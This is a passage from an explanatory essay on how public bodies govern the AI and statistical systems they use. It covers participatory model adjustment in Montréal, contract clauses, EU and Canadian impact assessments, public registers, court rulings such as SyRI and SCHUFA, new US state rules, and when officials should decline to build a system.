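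Most participation in AI gives people much less power. Elmqvist and colleagues cite research showing that developers usually ask for input only after making the main technical decisions, and that some consultations mostly serve to make a project look legitimate. They also think no community process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training the largest models. Participation works better when people adapt an existing model to a particular use. It can also be large. Contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages.

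*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal that worked with 30 community organisations over two years to test participation in AI, using images of public space. Participants suggested 634 concepts for judging public spaces, which the project reduced to six criteria. It then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, drawn from a set of 13,462. Mushkani used these comparisons to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, to produce more images like the ones people preferred.

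At a later workshop, residents judged the adjusted model against the original 2,100 times. They favoured the adjusted model 700 times, the original 300 times and neither 1,100 times. They therefore preferred the adjusted model in 70% of the judgements where they had a preference, but in only a third of all judgements. A company that reported only the 70% figure would make the adjustment look much more successful than it was.

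Mushkani treats the 1,100 neutral judgements as a "governance signal", a sign that a city should discuss the question further rather than train the model until a winner emerges. This makes sense if residents couldn't decide between different ideas of a good street. But they may also have found the two images equally good, equally bad or almost identical, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Asking people why they chose neither would help.

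Other evidence suggests that some of the disagreement is real. In Mushkani's studies of Montréal streets, one with 12 participants and another with 28, people agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive. Small-group discussion narrowed their differences on some criteria but didn't eliminate them. A picture also can't show everything that makes a place welcoming, such as how the police behave there.

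Participation still involves value judgements. Someone has to choose which organisations to invite, and reducing 634 concepts to six criteria leaves some concerns out. A larger or better-organised group could also dominate the comparisons. But residents can challenge choices like these more easily when the city keeps a record of them and asks for residents' views before deciding what the model is for.

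Participation is also most practical in public services, where people have the least choice. Communities can't train a rival to the largest models, but they can help decide how a city adapts one to plan streets or assess welfare claims. Residents can't switch to another planning department if they dislike the result, so a say in the system's criteria may matter more to them than a wide choice of chatbots.

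## What public bodies must disclose, assess and justify when they use AI

Residents can't switch to another planning department, but its officials have long had a duty to explain their decisions when asked. Courts have begun to extend this duty to software. In a 2017 Dutch case, officials had granted permits using figures from AERIUS, a program that calculated how much nitrogen farms and roads would deposit on protected natural areas. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program without waiting to be asked, because otherwise people could not challenge a permit on equal terms.

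On this reasoning, an official who picks a target variable or sets a threshold makes a public decision and owes people a justification. Lawmakers have since created duties for each stage of a system's life, from the contract to the appeal. Many of these duties have not yet taken effect, and there is little evidence so far that they lead to better decisions.

### What belongs in the contract

A public body has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. South Wales Police scanned crowds with facial recognition software whose manufacturer would not reveal its training data. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales accepted that the manufacturer might have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but ruled that the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software was not biased by race or sex. The police had never tried to do this, so they had broken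 their legal duty to consider equality.

A contract can prevent this by giving the buyer the right to test the software. Canadian federal rules give the government that right over proprietary systems that help make decisions about people, and let it bring in outside auditors. The contract should also require documents that state what the system predicts and which past cases it learned from. Such documents would have shown hospitals that the software they used to find their sickest patients predicted spending, and given them reason to ask why.

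The contract needs a separate clause on updates, because retraining can change who suffers from a system's mistakes, as it did with Smart Check. The buyer should be able to refuse an update until the buyer has repeated its tests. The buyer also needs to be able to change suppliers. In April 2025 the White House's budget office told American agencies to seek terms that let them move their data and models to another supplier. A departing supplier should also leave the records that people need for appeals.

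Some of these terms will become legal duties in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, whose main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems in areas such as benefits, hiring and policing. Companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give its maker, and the amendment lets regulators fine those that don't.

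The law leaves a gap for general-purpose products. If a city adapts a chatbot to assess benefit claims, the city can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A developer could put that restriction in its standard terms, leaving the city with all the duties of a provider but without the information it needs to fulfil them.

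### What an impact assessment reveals

Before they switch a system on, officials in many places must write down what it might do to people. The AI Act calls this a fundamental-rights impact assessment. It will apply to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, which reproduces the current text, they must describe:

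- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups might suffer
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

They then send the results to a national regulator, but don't need its approval. The Act separately requires most public authorities to enter a summary in an EU database.

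Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how officials will reduce it. The answers carry different weights and add up to a score, which determines the project's impact level (Government of Canada, 2025). There are four levels, with stricter rules at the higher ones.

A benefits system that gets 58% of the possible risk points would be at level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, a 15% deduction lowers the system to level II, where software may decide alone. Whoever sets the points therefore also decides when a department can do without a human decision-maker. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the designers have revised the criteria and the scoring since 2019.

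The table gives a rough assessment of which choices behind a welfare fraud score each document would bring into the open.

| Choice | EU assessment | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|
| To look for fraud rather than unclaimed benefits | No | Partly |
| What to predict, and whose labels to learn from | No | Partly |
| Which groups may suffer harm | Yes | Yes |
| How many honest people to investigate for each fraud caught | No | No |
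| What happens to someone with a high score | Yes | Yes |
| Whether to replace staff who might make fewer mistakes | No | No |

Canadian officials must state on a form why they want to automate and whether they considered alternatives. The suggested reasons include clearing a backlog and lowering costs, so an outsider can see from the answers what the institution prioritises. European officials must describe the process in which a system is used, but they don't have to justify the system's purpose.

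European privacy law partly fills this gap by requiring a data protection assessment that explains why the use of personal data is necessary and proportionate. The 2026 amendment lets officials copy relevant parts of that document into their rights assessment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that officials may just cite the privacy paperwork, which in practice mostly concerns data security, and overlook harms caused by a system's design. This concern is reasonable, but a city that has seriously examined whether it needs to score every applicant should be able to reuse that analysis.

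Neither assessment requires officials to say how they weighed the two kinds of error. To do so, they would only need to state how many honest applicants they are willing to investigate to catch one dishonest applicant.

Officials also need data to find out whom the errors affect. The 2026 amendment allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. EDRi objects that this will make such data a normal part of AI development. But a city without data on ethnicity can't measure whether its score wrongly flags one ethnic group more often, so the exception seems justified if the city deletes the data afterwards, as the rules require.

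### What the European assessment will miss, and when it starts

The AI Act applies only to software that counts as AI. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), warns that some simple statistical models might fall outside the definition even though they can discriminate too. Robodebt would almost certainly fall outside it, since it relied on simple arithmetic. Canada's directive covers any "system, tool or statistical model" that officials use to make or support an administrative decision about a client, so its scope matches the harm better.

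Companies can also exempt a system in a sensitive area if they judge that it only does minor or preparatory work. FRA's example is software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to help establish where they come from. If nobody corrects a mistake it makes, someone could lose protection. FRA found that people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The exemption couldn't cover a fraud score, because the Act always treats systems that profile people in these areas as high-risk. A company that uses the exemption no longer has to publish its reasons, or the countries where it sells the system, in the EU database.

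The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission also missed a February deadline and published draft guidance in May on what counts as high-risk.

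Public authorities that already use a system when the duties start have until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. A city that started using a fraud-scoring system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the Act required an assessment, though privacy law would still apply.

### Do officials do the assessments?

Few organisations seem to assess fundamental rights unless the law requires it. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA interviewed companies that make potentially high-risk AI systems and organisations that use them. None assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk, though some checked for bias.

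A legal duty doesn't guarantee many assessments either, at least at first. Canada issued its directive in 2019, but departments had submitted one assessment by February 2021, according to Borthwick (2021) in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. About three years later, 18 had been published, according to The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration agency. It also found that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that quality improved when lawyers and subject experts joined.

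The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also found that departments didn't have to publish the expert reviews of their systems, and that the rules were unclear about when they had to release an assessment. The government has since tightened the rules on both. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish the final results of its assessment before a system goes into production and update them when the system's function or scope changes.

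These figures measure compliance, not whether the departments that filled in the form made fairer decisions. Finding that out would require comparing similar systems with and without an assessment.

### Public registers

People need to know that an AI system exists before they can object to it, and a register lets them find out. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it and argue that the choice of what to record affects what officials have to answer for, so registers are not "neutral mirrors" of what a government does.

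The way Canada compiled its register supports this. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* calls the register an early version, which officials assembled from existing sources such as impact assessments, parliamentary answers and requests for information. A system that didn't appear in any of them could easily be missing. The 409 systems also can't be compared directly with the small number of impact assessments, because many government uses of AI don't involve a decision about a client.

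British departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. These include the process a tool replaced and the alternatives officials considered, so a good record would reveal more about priorities than the EU's assessment. But departments have been slow to write them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had made them compulsory for its main departments. The number has grown since. Some of the most important evidence has come out in other ways, such as the benefits ministry's own analysis of a fraud model, which campaigners obtained through a freedom of information request in 2024. It showed that the model selected people of different ages and nationalities at significantly different rates.

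Australia requires its agencies to publish statements about how they use AI, but journalist Chris Johnson (2026) reports research showing that many don't comply properly. Register entries can also be wrong, like the one for Smart Check in the Dutch register. A register would be more useful if officials had to add test results after a system had been running for a while, and if someone independent checked a sample of entries.

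### SyRI and the right to reasons

The best-known ruling on secret scoring concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), which let Dutch agencies combine records on matters such as tax, benefits, housing and debt to find people worth investigating for fraud. The government used it in poor neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

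In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal. The court objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The judges couldn't tell whether it discriminated against poor people or immigrants, so they couldn't conclude that its benefits justified such a large intrusion. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and they didn't ban risk scores.

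Officials may have a good reason to hide some details of a fraud model, but under the ruling, the state is likely to lose if they hide so much that a court can't test their justification.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by leaving the final decision to the lender. In 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula doesn't meet that requirement. Telling them how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret,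 a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the person's rights.

The AI Act adds a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty among the provisions with a grace period, so people can't rely on it yet.

American states have moved towards giving people rights after a decision is made. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments, but the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that it applies when software is more than a trivial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and public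 benefits. Organisations must give notice that they use such software and, if a decision goes against someone, explain in plain language what part it played.

*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the explanation is due within 30 days and that people can ask for a "meaningful" human review. But they can't sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 organisations normally get 60 days to fix a violation. People can have wrong facts corrected, but not predictions or scores. A benefits applicant could therefore correct the number of addresses on file, but could only ask a human to reconsider what the software inferred from it.

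California's rules start on the same day but are narrower. They cover larger businesses rather than public agencies, and apply only when software replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other information and has the power to overrule it. A rule like this would probably not cover a process like Amsterdam's, in which three employees handled each flagged application, even if the score influenced all three.

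Individual rights also can't expose some kinds of bias, however well they are drafted. If a Black patient had asked why the hospital software didn't select them for extra care, an accurate answer would have been that their predicted costs were too low. The patient could have checked every fact in the file and found no mistake, without learning that the software favoured healthier white patients. Only someone with data on many patients could have discovered that, so appeals can't replace audits.

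### Are these duties worth the trouble?

Supporters of these duties argue that they follow from public power, so a government that can take away someone's income should be able to explain why, whether the decision came from a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network. Even Pitt could accept this, because if all the values belong to the people who chose the target and threshold, those people should justify them.

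Many critics accept the principle but think that the assessments turn into paperwork. Amsterdam's experience supports their criticism better than poor compliance does. Reweighting Smart Check nearly closed the targeted gap on the test data, so officials who completed an assessment honestly at that point would have reported success, but the pilot then went badly. An assessment before deployment can establish what officials intend and what they should measure, but they also have to check the system once it is in use and publish what they find.

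Others object that the duties delay useful systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU's postponement only delayed the problem. In Colorado, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had never estimated what its draft rules would cost. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks on the Chamber's behalf that the duties start at least 12 months after the rules are final. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", an offer that doesn't bind anyone later.

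Using the score in the Colorado child-welfare trial seems to have prevented injuries, so spending a year on forms before using it could mean more injured children. But haste did harm in Australia, where a few worked examples would have exposed Robodebt's error. It is sensible to match the effort to the stakes and to let officials start with a small, closely monitored trial. Crenshaw's request for a cost estimate is also fair, as long as the estimate includes losses to people who receive wrong decisions.

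Critics also complain that the law holds software to a stricter standard than officials. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, yet no AI law would have required the city to test them. Supporters can reply that officials already have to give reasons and hear appeals, and that a biased caseworker affects one caseload while a faulty formula like Robodebt's can affect a whole country. People can also question a caseworker, but nobody could find out the reasons for the Dutch childcare model's results.

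This justifies extra duties for software, but it doesn't justify ignoring the manual process it would replace. If officials reject a model because it wrongly flags 20% of one group, they may be keeping a manual process that wrongly flags 30%. They should run the same tests on both, as Amsterdam did.

### When the right answer is not to build

Neither the European nor the Canadian assessment can result in a formal refusal. The European regulator receives the results but does not have to approve them, and Canada's highest impact level requires more safeguards. Officials must therefore judge for themselves when to stop.

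Public bodies should refuse to use an AI system if even perfect predictions wouldn't make it defensible, as with the Dutch childcare model. They should also refuse if the question can't be answered from the available data, as with Robodebt, which calculated fortnightly earnings from a yearly total, or if a supplier's secrecy would prevent them from giving reasons to the people affected. In these cases a trial would only expose people to harm, because no result could make the system acceptable.

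More often the doubt is about performance, and a trial can be worthwhile if officials decide beforehand what would make them stop. Amsterdam gave up Smart Check after the pilot missed its aims. But long before the pilot, the Participation Council had objected that the project was disproportionate. That objection didn't depend on how well the model worked, so the city should have answered it before testing the model on anyone.

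A decision not to build needs published reasons as well, since caseworkers will still be choosing whom to investigate.
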